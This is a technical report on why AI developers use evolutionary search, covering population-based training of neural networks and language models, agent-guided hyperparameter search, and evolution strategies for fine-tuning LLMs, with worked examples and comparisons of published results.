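# Evolutionary search methods in modern AI development

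## Variation, selection and inheritance as a search procedure

Evolutionary search makes variants of existing candidates, scores them, and builds the next candidates from those that scored well. AI developers use it to tune the training of neural networks, to choose the networks' layout and, with systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to improve programs that a language model rewrites. Their reliance on it is a little odd, because they have a good deal of theory about what they build, and they have language models that write working code on request. Farmers, by contrast, breed crops because for most of history nobody could write a genome. Why do developers who can design things directly still use evolutionary search, and would far more capable designers do the same?

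Whether even the best designers need evolutionary search matters for the long-run future. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A civilization of AI minds that had unified in this way might want to stop evolution among its own members, because competition between self-copying agents may not favor what the civilization values. Bostrom counts this among a singleton's possible advantages, since it could deliberately reshape the fitness function of the whole population. He adds that a superintelligent singleton might also use evolutionary algorithms itself, to increase its internal diversity. If only weak designers need evolutionary search, such a civilization could give up variation and selection entirely. Otherwise, it would have to keep using the method while preventing the agents it produces from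 competing on their own account.

### The general loop

A candidate is a single item in the search, which can be a set of network weights, an architecture, a program, or a hyperparameter (a training setting, such as the learning rate, that training does not learn). The population is the set of candidates the search holds at one time. The steps below follow the general scheme that Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* sets out for the whole field.

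1. Start: fill the population with random candidates, or with some that already work.
2. Vary: make new candidates, either by changing one existing candidate (mutation) or by combining two or more (crossover).
3. Score: run the evaluator, the test or program that gives each candidate its score, also known as its fitness.
4. Select: choose which candidates to keep and breed from, favoring high scores. A common method draws a few at random and takes the best of them.
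5. Inherit: build the next candidates out of the chosen ones, so that they start with what their parents had already gained.
6. Repeat, until some candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

Selection is cumulative when it repeats over generations and later candidates inherit earlier gains. Scoring candidates has traditionally taken most of the computation. Eiben and Schoenauer put its share at 99% in most real-world problems, so researchers usually compare methods by how many candidates they have to try.

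Several people arrived at this loop separately. Turing wrote of "genetic or evolutionary search" in 1948, and Bremermann had run computer tests of the idea by 1962, according to the review *Intelligent Computing* (2022). During the 1960s, Rechenberg and Schwefel in Germany developed evolution strategies, which mutate lists of real numbers by adding random noise. In the United States, Holland developed genetic algorithms, which work on strings of bits and rely heavily on crossover, while Fogel evolved simple automata by mutation alone. Koza's genetic programming, which followed in the early 1990s, evolves programs stored as trees of functions and inputs. Koza also used it to discover mathematical formulas, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025). Some researchers long thought crossover essential and others thought it harmful, but Eiben and Schoenauer report that the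 field eventually agreed its usefulness depends on the problem.

### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Neural networks mostly learn by gradient descent instead. A network's weights are numbers, often billions of them, and a formula measures the network's error on training examples. The algorithm uses calculus to find, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Each pass gives a direction for every weight, whereas an evaluator in an evolutionary search gives one number per candidate. But gradient descent requires the error to vary smoothly with the weights, and a change to a line of a program has no derivative. Eiben and Schoenauer consider it a mistake to compete with good numerical methods on problems those methods handle well, and recommend evolutionary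 methods where numerical ones fail or do not apply.

In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its weights to make actions that received higher rewards more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to a language model's own sampled answers, using an automatic check to assign the rewards. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer receives +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A gradient step then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are wrong, every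 reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### A hidden string of 20 bits

Suppose the task is to match a hidden string of 20 zeros and ones, and the evaluator counts the correct positions. The simplest approach, repeated sampling, draws many candidates independently and keeps the best, with no inheritance between them. There are 2²⁰ possible strings, so a perfect match takes about 1.05 million tries on average.

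A search can instead start from one random 20-bit string, flip one random bit at a time, and keep each change unless the score drops. With k bits wrong, the chance that a flip repairs one of them is k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k tries on average. If ten bits start wrong, the average total is 20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1, or about 59 tries. Doerr and Doerr (2013) analyzed this procedure for strings of any length in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*. For 40 bits with half of them wrong, their formula gives about 144 tries, while repeated sampling would need about 1.1 trillion.

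The flips are random throughout, so all of the saving comes from keeping correct bits once the search has found them. That depends on an evaluator that gives partial credit. If the evaluator instead gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for anything else, all wrong strings tie. A search that accepts ties then moves at random and needs about 1.11 million flips from the same start, slightly worse than guessing, because it keeps returning to strings it has already tried. A search that accepts only strict improvements never leaves its first string unless that string is one bit from the target. Theorists call this the needle problem, and *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) gives exact running times for the bit-flipping rule on a generalized version.

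Inheritance also has to be faithful. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, studied a model in which each candidate is a number and its score is that number. Fresh candidates come from a standard bell curve. Mutation multiplies the parent by a factor μ and adds random noise. Leaving crossover aside, there are three cases:

- If μ is below 1, so that children lose part of their parent's gain, the best score after n tries grows only like the square root of log n, the same slow rate as repeated sampling.
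- If μ is exactly 1, the best score grows in proportion to n. With noise as wide as the original bell curve, a thousand tries reach about 400, against about 3.2 for repeated sampling.
- If μ is above 1, so that mutation itself tends to improve on the parent, growth is exponential.

The model is useful for showing the dependence on inheritance, but its magnitudes do not carry over to real tasks because it has no limit on improvement and no dead ends.

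### Four procedures that share a name

People often call quite different procedures evolutionary. Repeated sampling has no inheritance. The bit-flipping search has inheritance, but it is hill climbing from one candidate. On a problem with local optima, it stops at the first candidate that no small change improves, even if much better ones exist.

A population with cumulative selection can keep several lines of descent going, so one may advance while another is stuck. It can also combine them. If one 20-bit string has its first ten bits right and another has its last ten right, a single crossover at the midpoint produces the correct string. But selection reduces the variety that makes this possible. Descendants of one strong candidate take over, and the search keeps evaluating near-copies. Eiben and Schoenauer call this premature convergence.

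Some searches therefore also protect diversity. They may lower the scores of candidates that resemble others, or keep an archive of past candidates chosen for both variety and score. Brandenberger and colleagues proved that a store of varied candidates is necessary for some problems. In their example, the searcher wants to identify a hidden string of n bits, each candidate is an equation about those bits, and crossover adds two equations together. With room to keep w candidates, the best possible strategy needs on the order of w + 2ⁿ⁻ʷ queries. For 20 bits, ignoring constant factors, that means about 21 queries with room for 20 equations, about 1,000 with room for ten, and about 262,000 with room for two. The result is unusually strong because it covers every possible strategy, but the proof measures diversity by the number of stored candidates, and the pieces in its example are worth little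 until combined. How often real design problems are like that is an empirical question.

Reinforcement learning resembles evolutionary search because it also samples and strengthens what did well. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), GRPO with an error-free checker reduces to "pure selection" and follows a form of the replicator dynamics, equations from biology in which types with above-average fitness gain share. If this resemblance were enough to make a method evolutionary, much of the training of current language models would qualify, and asking why developers still use evolution would be pointless. From here on, this report calls a method evolutionary only if each round copies and alters the same things that the evaluator scores. GRPO doesn't meet this definition because the checker scores answers while the gradient step changes weights, and no answer is the parent of another.

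Some large searches are borderline cases of evolutionary search. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) likens OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to evolution. In that work, about 10,000 concurrent AI agents shared intermediate findings, built on the promising ones and reached a solution in about 88 hours. The search meets the narrower definition to the extent that agents used scored findings as starting material for later attempts. Any agents that only worked independently in parallel were doing repeated sampling.

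### Blind and guided variation

The mutations in the 20-bit example were blind, meaning that the search made them without regard to what was likely to work. Guided variation comes from something that predicts what will work, such as an engineer or a language model. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, clarifies the term "blind" in two ways. First, blind mutations can differ in probability. Ultraviolet light raises the mutation rate in some stretches of DNA, but the mutations are still blind because their usefulness has no influence on whether they occur. Second, blindness requires more than an inventor being unable to know in advance whether an idea will succeed. The philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Donald Campbell sometimes used the word in that looser sense, which would include almost every engineering prototype.

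Variation can be guided to different degrees, and the bit string shows how the need for selection falls as guidance increases. An operator that picks a wrong bit half the time, however few remain, makes ten repairs in 20 tries on average, instead of 59. The search still needs the evaluator, because without it the operator would spoil as many bits as it mended. An operator that always picks a wrong bit finishes in ten tries and needs no selection. Kronfeldner makes the same point about biology, where selection would be superfluous if the causes of variation always produced the adaptive variant. The case for very capable designers using breeding depends largely on how close they can come to always choosing the right change.

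Language models have made variation in AI practice somewhat less random. Brandenberger and colleagues note that a typical system shows the model a candidate with its score and asks for a better version. Each such call takes far more compute than a random flip, so populations have often shrunk to dozens or low hundreds of candidates. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a more extreme case, in which AI systems design their own successors and a successor may have little in common with its parent. In his model, fitness can fall indefinitely without further assumptions. It converges to the best reachable value if fitness is bounded and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself, which restores faithful inheritance.

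Guided variation can also be narrow, since a model that predicts well may keep predicting the same thing. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change so that selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Classical random mutation showed no comparable convergence. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the programs came from a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid and the main model was lightweight. However, the pattern persisted across the prompts and model families tested.

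### Who controls selection

In designer-controlled evolution, a designer sets the evaluator, owns the computing power and decides which candidates to keep or use. In uncontrolled evolution, some agents survive and get copied more than others without a designer directing them. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes nearly the same distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, and *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, contrasts domesticated with feral AI. One of Boudry's examples of uncontrolled evolution is Tierra, a simulated world, sealed off from other computers, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved in Tierra without anyone selecting for them.

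Whether anyone controls selection is a separate question from whether variation is blind or guided. A plant breeder controls selection over blind mutations, while AI agents beyond anyone's control might design their offspring with great care. Harris's model combines guided variation with outside control, since humans cannot choose which successor a program proposes but do choose whether to run it. Cases with many choosers are harder to classify. When thousands of people copy and modify an openly released model, Müller and colleagues see something closer to ecology than to breeding, while Boudry sees many breeders, as there were for dogs and medieval crops.

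## Population-based training of models and their settings

Population-based training combines evolutionary search with gradient descent. Several copies of a network train in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. From time to time, the algorithm replaces the weights and hyperparameters of the weaker copies with those of the stronger ones, then makes small random changes to the hyperparameters. DeepMind researchers introduced the method in 2017 and used it mostly to train game-playing agents. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies it to RLVR, the training on automatically checked answers that produced today's reasoning models.

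### Why one fixed setting is often wrong

The learning rate sets how far each gradient step moves the weights. A large value speeds up early learning but can keep a nearly trained network from converging, so engineers usually lower it on a schedule. Good schedules are hard to write in advance, especially in reinforcement learning, where the data a network sees depend on what it has already learned to do. The number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of points where the rate can change. With ten plausible values and five phases of training, there are 100,000 schedules for the learning rate alone, and testing one properly takes a full training run.

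*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes two usual ways to choose training settings. Developers can start many runs at once with different fixed settings and keep the best run. This is repeated sampling, and it wastes the compute used on every other run. They can also try settings one after another and learn from each result, which tends to find better values but takes many times as long as a single run. Some runs also fail outright, and in RLVR a model whose performance has collapsed may never recover through further training.

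### Gradient descent inside, selection outside

The 2017 algorithm starts like the parallel search, with random settings for each member of the population, and then repeats these steps:

1. Train each member by gradient descent under its own settings.
2. Score it on the measure the developers care about.
3. If it ranks in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a random member of the top 20%.
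4. Multiply each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
5. Resume training from the copied weights.

Each member goes through the loop at its own pace, so the whole search takes about as long as one ordinary run. The percentages and factors above come from one common version of the method. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried other selection rules, and they used factors of 0.5 and 2 for image generators.

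Nearly all the learning happens in the first step. Selection only determines which partly trained networks get more training, and under what settings, without adjusting individual weights. Each copy inherits everything its donor has learned, so Jaderberg and colleagues relate the method to "Lamarckian" algorithms, named after the old theory that parents pass on traits acquired during life. The changes to the settings are blind, and the loop copies the same networks that it scores, so the method is evolutionary in the narrower sense even though it uses gradient descent.

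The outer loop can also optimize an objective that gradient descent cannot. In a toy problem from Jaderberg and colleagues, the aim is to maximize 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but gradient descent can use only 1.2 − (ax² + by²), where a and b are hyperparameters. One run has a = 1 and b = 0, and the other has the reverse. On its own, each run brings one variable to zero, leaves the other at 0.9 and ends with a true score of about 0.4. If the worse run copies the better one's x and y every four steps and makes small random changes to its own a and b, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Copying produces most of that gain, and the random changes add little.

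The real experiments compared population-based training with random search using the same number of workers. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, population-based training raised the best agent's average from 93% of human performance to 106%. On four Atari games the average rose from 147% to 181%, and on small StarCraft II tasks from 36% to 39%. For English-to-German translation, the baseline was a schedule that people had already tuned heavily, and BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, rose only slightly, from 22.30 to 22.65. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried training from the start with the settings that the 3D-task population had reached by the end. This did worse than the full method, so some of the benefit came from changing the settings during training.

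The main weakness is that the loop is greedy. It favours changes that raise the score now, even if they do harm later. Cutting the learning rate, for example, often raises the score immediately but slows learning afterwards. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), the network can end up worse than one trained on a good hand-tuned schedule, though this didn't happen in the translation experiment. Population size also matters. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results, while 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains.

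### Games and robot hands

Google soon built a general version that treats each training program as a black box. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) used it to train WaveNet, a speech synthesis model. The best-known uses were in games.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooter Quake III. A five-minute match involves thousands of actions but ends in one result, from which an agent can learn very little about which actions helped. Each agent therefore had an internal reward, a set of values for events such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained each agent on this reward, while population-based training used selection to change the internal rewards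 according to how often the agents won.

Pairs of these agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than pairs of humans with experience of such games. After twelve hours of practice, two professional game testers won only 25% of games against a fixed pair of agents. The agents reacted faster and aimed better than people, but they kept an advantage when the researchers cut their accuracy to human levels. It is harder to judge how much selection contributed to these results, because the agents also had a new kind of memory and trained against varied opponents.

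AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a less clear case of population-based training. The early version, which beat a professional in December 2018, used the method, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), a conference paper that interprets the system as evolutionary computation. The later version reached the game's top league and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes training this version as 12 agents in a training league for 44 days and regularly saving copies of them as opponents, almost 900 in all.

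The league was meant to stop the agents from cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one and loses to an older one. The three main agents played more often against opponents that beat them, and nine "exploiter" agents searched for weaknesses. Exploiters periodically returned to their starting network, which kept them varied. The league looks more like an archive of opponents than a breeding population, although Xu and colleagues count AlphaStar among the successes of population-based training. Much of AlphaStar's skill also came from imitating human games, since the network that had learned only by imitation already ranked above 84% of players.

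Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, trained simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to grasp, throw and turn objects. The top 30% of agents continued unchanged, the middle 40% kept their weights but had their settings mutated, and the bottom 30% were replaced by mutated copies of top agents. Copying began only after 200 million simulation steps, so that an agent with a lucky start could not take over the population immediately.

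Eight agents trained this way did better than the best of eight independent runs on every task, with equal compute. In the hardest one-armed task, turning an object to a target position and orientation, none of the eight independent runs reached the required precision of one centimeter. Larger populations did better still but used more compute. The best agent among 32 sometimes put the object down on the table, turned it and picked it up again, which was slower but made a drop less likely. These results all came from simulation, and Petrenko and colleagues caution that the agents' aggressive movements could damage a real robot.

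### Eight language models in parallel

Xu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, adapted the DexPBT design to language models and called the result Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT). Their main experiments used eight learners, all starting from the same Qwen3.5 model, with 4 billion parameters on three benchmarks and 9 billion on the fourth. Each learner trained by RLVR on four Nvidia B200 GPUs, updating a small add-on to the network called a LoRA adapter. The baseline was eight independent RLVR runs with the same hardware and training time. On most benchmarks, each learner trained for 66 hours, so each group of eight used 2,112 GPU-hours.

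To compare learners fairly, PBPT compares each one with the most recent version of each peer that had used no more running time than the learner has. Comparing them at equal step counts would mean unequal compute, because a learner with small batches may finish many steps while another finishes one, and comparing their latest versions would favor whichever had run longest.

The scores are also noisy. The validation set for Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, has 229 problems with two sampled answers each, so the standard error of one score can be close to two percentage points. PBPT therefore considers changing only the bottom quarter of the population, which means two learners out of eight, and applies two thresholds:

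- Replace the learner if it trails the best peer by more than the population's standard deviation or 5% of the best score, whichever is larger.
- Otherwise, mutate its settings and keep its weights if it trails by more than a tenth of the standard deviation or 2% of the best score, again whichever is larger.

Suppose the best learner scores 80% and the standard deviation is two points. The thresholds are then 4 and 1.6 points. A learner near the bottom with 75% loses its weights, one with 77% keeps them but gets new settings, and one with 79% continues as before.

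A replaced learner copies the weights of a random donor, which can be one of the current leaders or an earlier checkpoint that scored at least as well as the current best. Crossover then takes each setting from either the donor or the learner itself, with equal probability. Each setting then has a 20% chance of mutating. Numerical settings that mutate go up or down by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5, and categorical ones, such as the reinforcement learning objective, switch to another option.

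The table shows test accuracy on Enigmata, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "tuned" runs started from settings the researchers had refined over several trial runs. The "poor" runs started from settings that looked plausible but made training unstable, including a higher learning rate. "Best" means the learner with the highest validation score, which is the one a developer would normally keep.

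| Method | Tuned: mean of 8 | Tuned: best | Poor: mean of 8 | Poor: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.40% | 78.00% | 40.87% | 45.86% |
| Selection without mutation | 77.73% | 77.76% | 70.07% | 70.47% |
| Full PBPT | 77.59% | 78.12% | 76.40% | 76.74% |

Starting from tuned settings, PBPT raised the mean by about two points but barely changed the best result. The mean somewhat overstates the benefit of any method that replaces poorly performing models with copies of better ones. A developer who needs one good model could have trained eight separately and kept the best, with almost the same result.

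With poor settings, however, the independent runs improved at first and then deteriorated, while PBPT kept improving and finished slightly above the average of the tuned independent runs. Selection without mutation supplied 29 of the 36 points gained, even though every learner kept the same poor settings throughout, probably because copying from leaders and earlier checkpoints kept undoing the damage. Mutation added the last six points by improving the settings.

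The other benchmarks had more room for improvement. On Nemotron, a mix of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks, PBPT raised the mean score from 49.28% to 60.57% and the best from 56.81% to 62.03%. Xu and colleagues also ran a version with varied starting settings and no later selection, which amounts to random search around the tuned values. Its mean was only 45.89%, but its best learner reached 60.01%. That is almost the same as the best score of 60.06% from a repeat of the full method with a new random seed.

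On AppWorld, where models write code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps, PBPT's best learner scored 86.90% on the normal test, compared with 78.47% for the best independent run. On the harder test it scored lower, 64.24% to 68.35%. PBPT had the higher mean on both tests. There is therefore strong evidence that PBPT makes good results more reliable, but mixed evidence that it improves on the best of several independent runs.

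### Do better starting settings explain the gain?

Xu and colleagues tested on Nemotron whether PBPT helps only by finding good settings, which developers could then use in an ordinary run. They combined the final settings of the eight learners into one configuration, using the median for numbers and a majority vote for most other choices, and trained eight new independent learners with it from the beginning. These learners beat the original baseline but did not match PBPT, so better starting values don't account for the whole gain.

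Some other fixed configuration might still have matched PBPT, since the test does not rule this out. Settings that suit the end of training may be wrong for the beginning, and no learner may ever have used the median settings together. On Enigmata, the learning rate rose early and then fell, and the learners later sampled more answers per problem. Another variant, which let low-performing learners mutate their settings but never copy from one another, averaged 52.19% on Nemotron, much closer to the baseline than to PBPT. Inheriting weights seems to matter more on Nemotron than changing settings during the run.

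PBPT could also mutate the sampling temperature used in evaluation, which controls how random a model's answers are. A smaller part of the gain came from this rather than from training. With the temperature held constant, the Nemotron mean fell from 60.57% to 58.60%, still well above the baseline.

It is unknown whether these results carry over to the largest models. The models here were small, training changed only adapters, and most conditions had a single population. Xu and colleagues note that the method had rarely been used to train language models before. One obstacle is that a population multiplies the hardware needed at any one time. Doubling the population to 16 learners raised the highest single Enigmata test score from 79.36% to 80.96%, but it took twice the compute. Some of that increase may be luck, because the scores are noisy and a larger population gives more of them from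 which to take the maximum.

### An agent in place of random changes

A language model that understands training might choose better changes than random mutation does. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Amazon, described in *LLMZERO*. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 reads the training curves, diagnoses problems, changes several settings together and picks an earlier checkpoint to resume from. A tree search selects which branch to extend, and a second agent stops unpromising runs. The system still uses variation, scoring and inheritance, as population-based training does, but the agent guides the variation and the search extends one branch at a time.

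In one run on music-theory questions, the agent tightened five settings and validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It concluded that the updates had become too cautious and loosened the settings, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. On four tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, LLMZero beat grid search by 6% to 15% in relative terms. Its lead over random search was sometimes small. On a set of chemistry tasks, for example, it scored 40.5% against 39.4%.

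Inheritance mattered here as well. When Fang and colleagues stopped the system from building on earlier checkpoints, accuracy on the music task dropped from 82.2% to 72.8%. The quality of the model guiding the search also mattered. In a smaller experiment on the same task, accuracy was 44.0% with ordinary training and no search, 61.5% with search guided by Claude Opus 4.8, and 39.5% with search guided by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. With 200 test questions, the gap between Haiku and no search could be chance, but the gap between Haiku and Opus is too large for that.

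Fang and colleagues did not run population-based training for comparison, because running eight of their training jobs at once would have needed 256 GPUs. The two approaches led to one similar pattern of sampling more answers per problem as training went on.

Xu and colleagues report less encouraging results from letting agents make the population's decisions, including changes to prompts and to the software around the model. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no scores, these systems were fragile and depended heavily on the prompt, the choice of agent and how it represented possible changes. LLMZero has a narrower task. It follows a fixed workflow, and its prompts include human-written explanations of the training measurements, because language models often confuse them. Fang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by training several runs in parallel and having an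 agent choose the changes.

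## Evolution strategies for adjusting network weights

Evolution strategies adjust a network's weights directly, whereas population-based training leaves the weights to gradient descent and uses selection only to decide which networks continue. In each round, the method makes several copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the original weights toward the noise added to the high-scoring copies. It needs no derivatives, so it can train networks that gradient descent cannot, such as those with whole-number weights. Since 2025, several groups have used it to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, although many researchers had thought it hopeless for large models. The groups disagree about how well it works and how much the models forget during fine-tuning.

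### From scored noise to a slope

Take a single weight x with a score f(x). The procedure draws N random numbers ε₁, …, ε_N from a standard bell curve and scores the noisy copies x + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise. It then computes

g = (1/Nσ) × Σ f(x + σεᵢ) εᵢ

and replaces x with x + αg, where α is the learning rate.

The quantity g estimates the slope of f. For small σ, f(x + σε) is close to f(x) + σε f′(x). Multiplying by ε gives f(x)ε + σε² f′(x). Over many draws, ε averages 0 and ε² averages 1, so this expression averages σf′(x), and dividing by σ gives the slope. In a network, each weight gets its own independent noise, so one set of scores gives an estimated slope for every weight.

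Suppose f(x) = −(x − 3)², which peaks at x = 3. The search starts at x = 0 with σ = 1 and draws the noise values +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5.

| Noise | Noisy copy | Score | Score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | −16 | +16 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | −6.25 | −3.125 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −12.25 | +6.125 |

The last column adds up to 15, and dividing by four gives an estimated slope of 3.75. The true slope at 0 is 6. The estimate is too low because the squares of these four noise values average 0.625 instead of 1, and 0.625 × 6 is 3.75. The step still goes in the right direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, x moves from 0 to 0.375 and its score rises from −9 to about −6.9.

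The method also works when f has jumps, as it does when f counts the correct answers on a test. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that g estimates the slope of a smoothed version of f, the average score of the copies scattered around x. That average changes smoothly with x even where f jumps.

### Why high dimension looked fatal

The first evolution strategies compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Later versions used a weighted average of all the offspring. Salimans and colleagues applied this approach to deep learning in 2017, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, and matched reinforcement learning on video games and simulated control tasks. The method ran well on many machines at once because each machine could recreate the others' noise from shared random seeds,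 so they only had to exchange scores. For the population Salimans and colleagues used, Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, while Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, give 10,000. The networks in this line of work had at most a few million weights.

Language models have billions of weights, and each noisy copy returns only one number. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to the direction that would improve performance. In the simplest model in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), an update moves the weights a distance α in the useful direction and about α√(d/N) in irrelevant ones, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the irrelevant movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement. Making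 the two equal would take about as many copies as there are weights.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from the same geometry that applying evolution strategies directly to a large language model is "ineffective and unstable", and that the search should take place in a much smaller space containing the useful directions. The geometry is right, but the conclusion holds only if weight changes in the irrelevant directions do harm, and in pretrained language models most of those changes have little effect on the task being trained.

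### Thirty noisy copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues, at Cognizant and MIT, fine-tuned all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30 perturbed copies. They standardized the scores in each round, as GRPO does with its rewards. To save memory, they added the noise to one layer at a time and later subtracted it, storing only the random seeds. Each copy answered deterministically, so differences in score came from the weights rather than from random word sampling.

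Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that usually trains a second network to predict rewards. All methods used the same number of training evaluations. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GRPO sampling 30 answers per problem.

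| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on every model, although Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. The result was most striking for the smallest model, which almost never solved a puzzle and so gave reinforcement learning almost no successes to reinforce.

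Dailey and colleagues took checkpoints from a run on small Sudoku puzzles and computed updates from populations of different sizes. As the population grew, the average improvement per update rose and then leveled off at about 30 copies, while the updates kept getting shorter. Their explanation for why 30 copies were enough is that a larger population only reduces the irrelevant movement in each update, and that once this movement is too small to hurt the score, adding copies brings no further improvement.

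Thirty is not the right number in every case, however. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that an earlier method needed only a single pair of opposite noise values. That method used the model's prediction error as a finely graded score, whereas a right-or-wrong score often fails to separate two copies. Standardizing the scores makes this worse in very small populations. With two copies, any difference in score becomes +1 and −1, whether one copy was far better or they differed by a single lucky answer.

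### The dispute over GRPO and forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' code on two small models and four sets of reasoning problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were about four points or less, but on Countdown with Llama 3.2 1B the gap was 22 points. Two of the models appear in both papers, which makes it possible to compare Countdown accuracy directly:

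| Model | Evolution strategies: Qiu | Evolution strategies: Abdi | GRPO: Qiu | GRPO: Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.3 | 53.0 | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 37.6 |

The largest differences are in the GRPO columns. Abdi and colleagues report the highest validation score of each run, which inflates the results for both methods, but that can hardly explain why GRPO scored about three or four times as high in their experiments. Much of the apparent advantage of evolution strategies on Countdown probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues mention implementation, settings and evaluation as possible causes of the discrepancy.

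In a third comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found the methods roughly equal. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, one task at a time. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 rounds, evolution strategies were ahead on three tasks but almost seven points behind on chemistry.

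The second dispute is about how much of its existing ability a model loses while it learns a new task. Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy neared its maximum after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had also moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. Evolution strategies changed nearly all the weights, while GRPO left around 95% of them practically unchanged.

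Qiu and colleagues had reported almost the opposite. They rewarded a model for short answers and measured its drift from the original model by KL divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the same text. Evolution strategies reached a given reward with less drift than GRPO. They also never produced the short strings of meaningless symbols that GRPO sometimes produced when the researchers didn't penalize drift.

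Hoy and colleagues' measurements help to reconcile these findings. Qiu and colleagues measured drift on the kind of prompt they were training on, whereas Abdi and colleagues tested an unrelated skill. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on Countdown alone, its answers to Countdown problems drifted less under evolution strategies than under GRPO (0.21 against 0.38), in line with Qiu and colleagues. But on tasks outside the current training, evolution strategies usually caused more drift. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by a median of 0.31, against 0.01 for GRPO.

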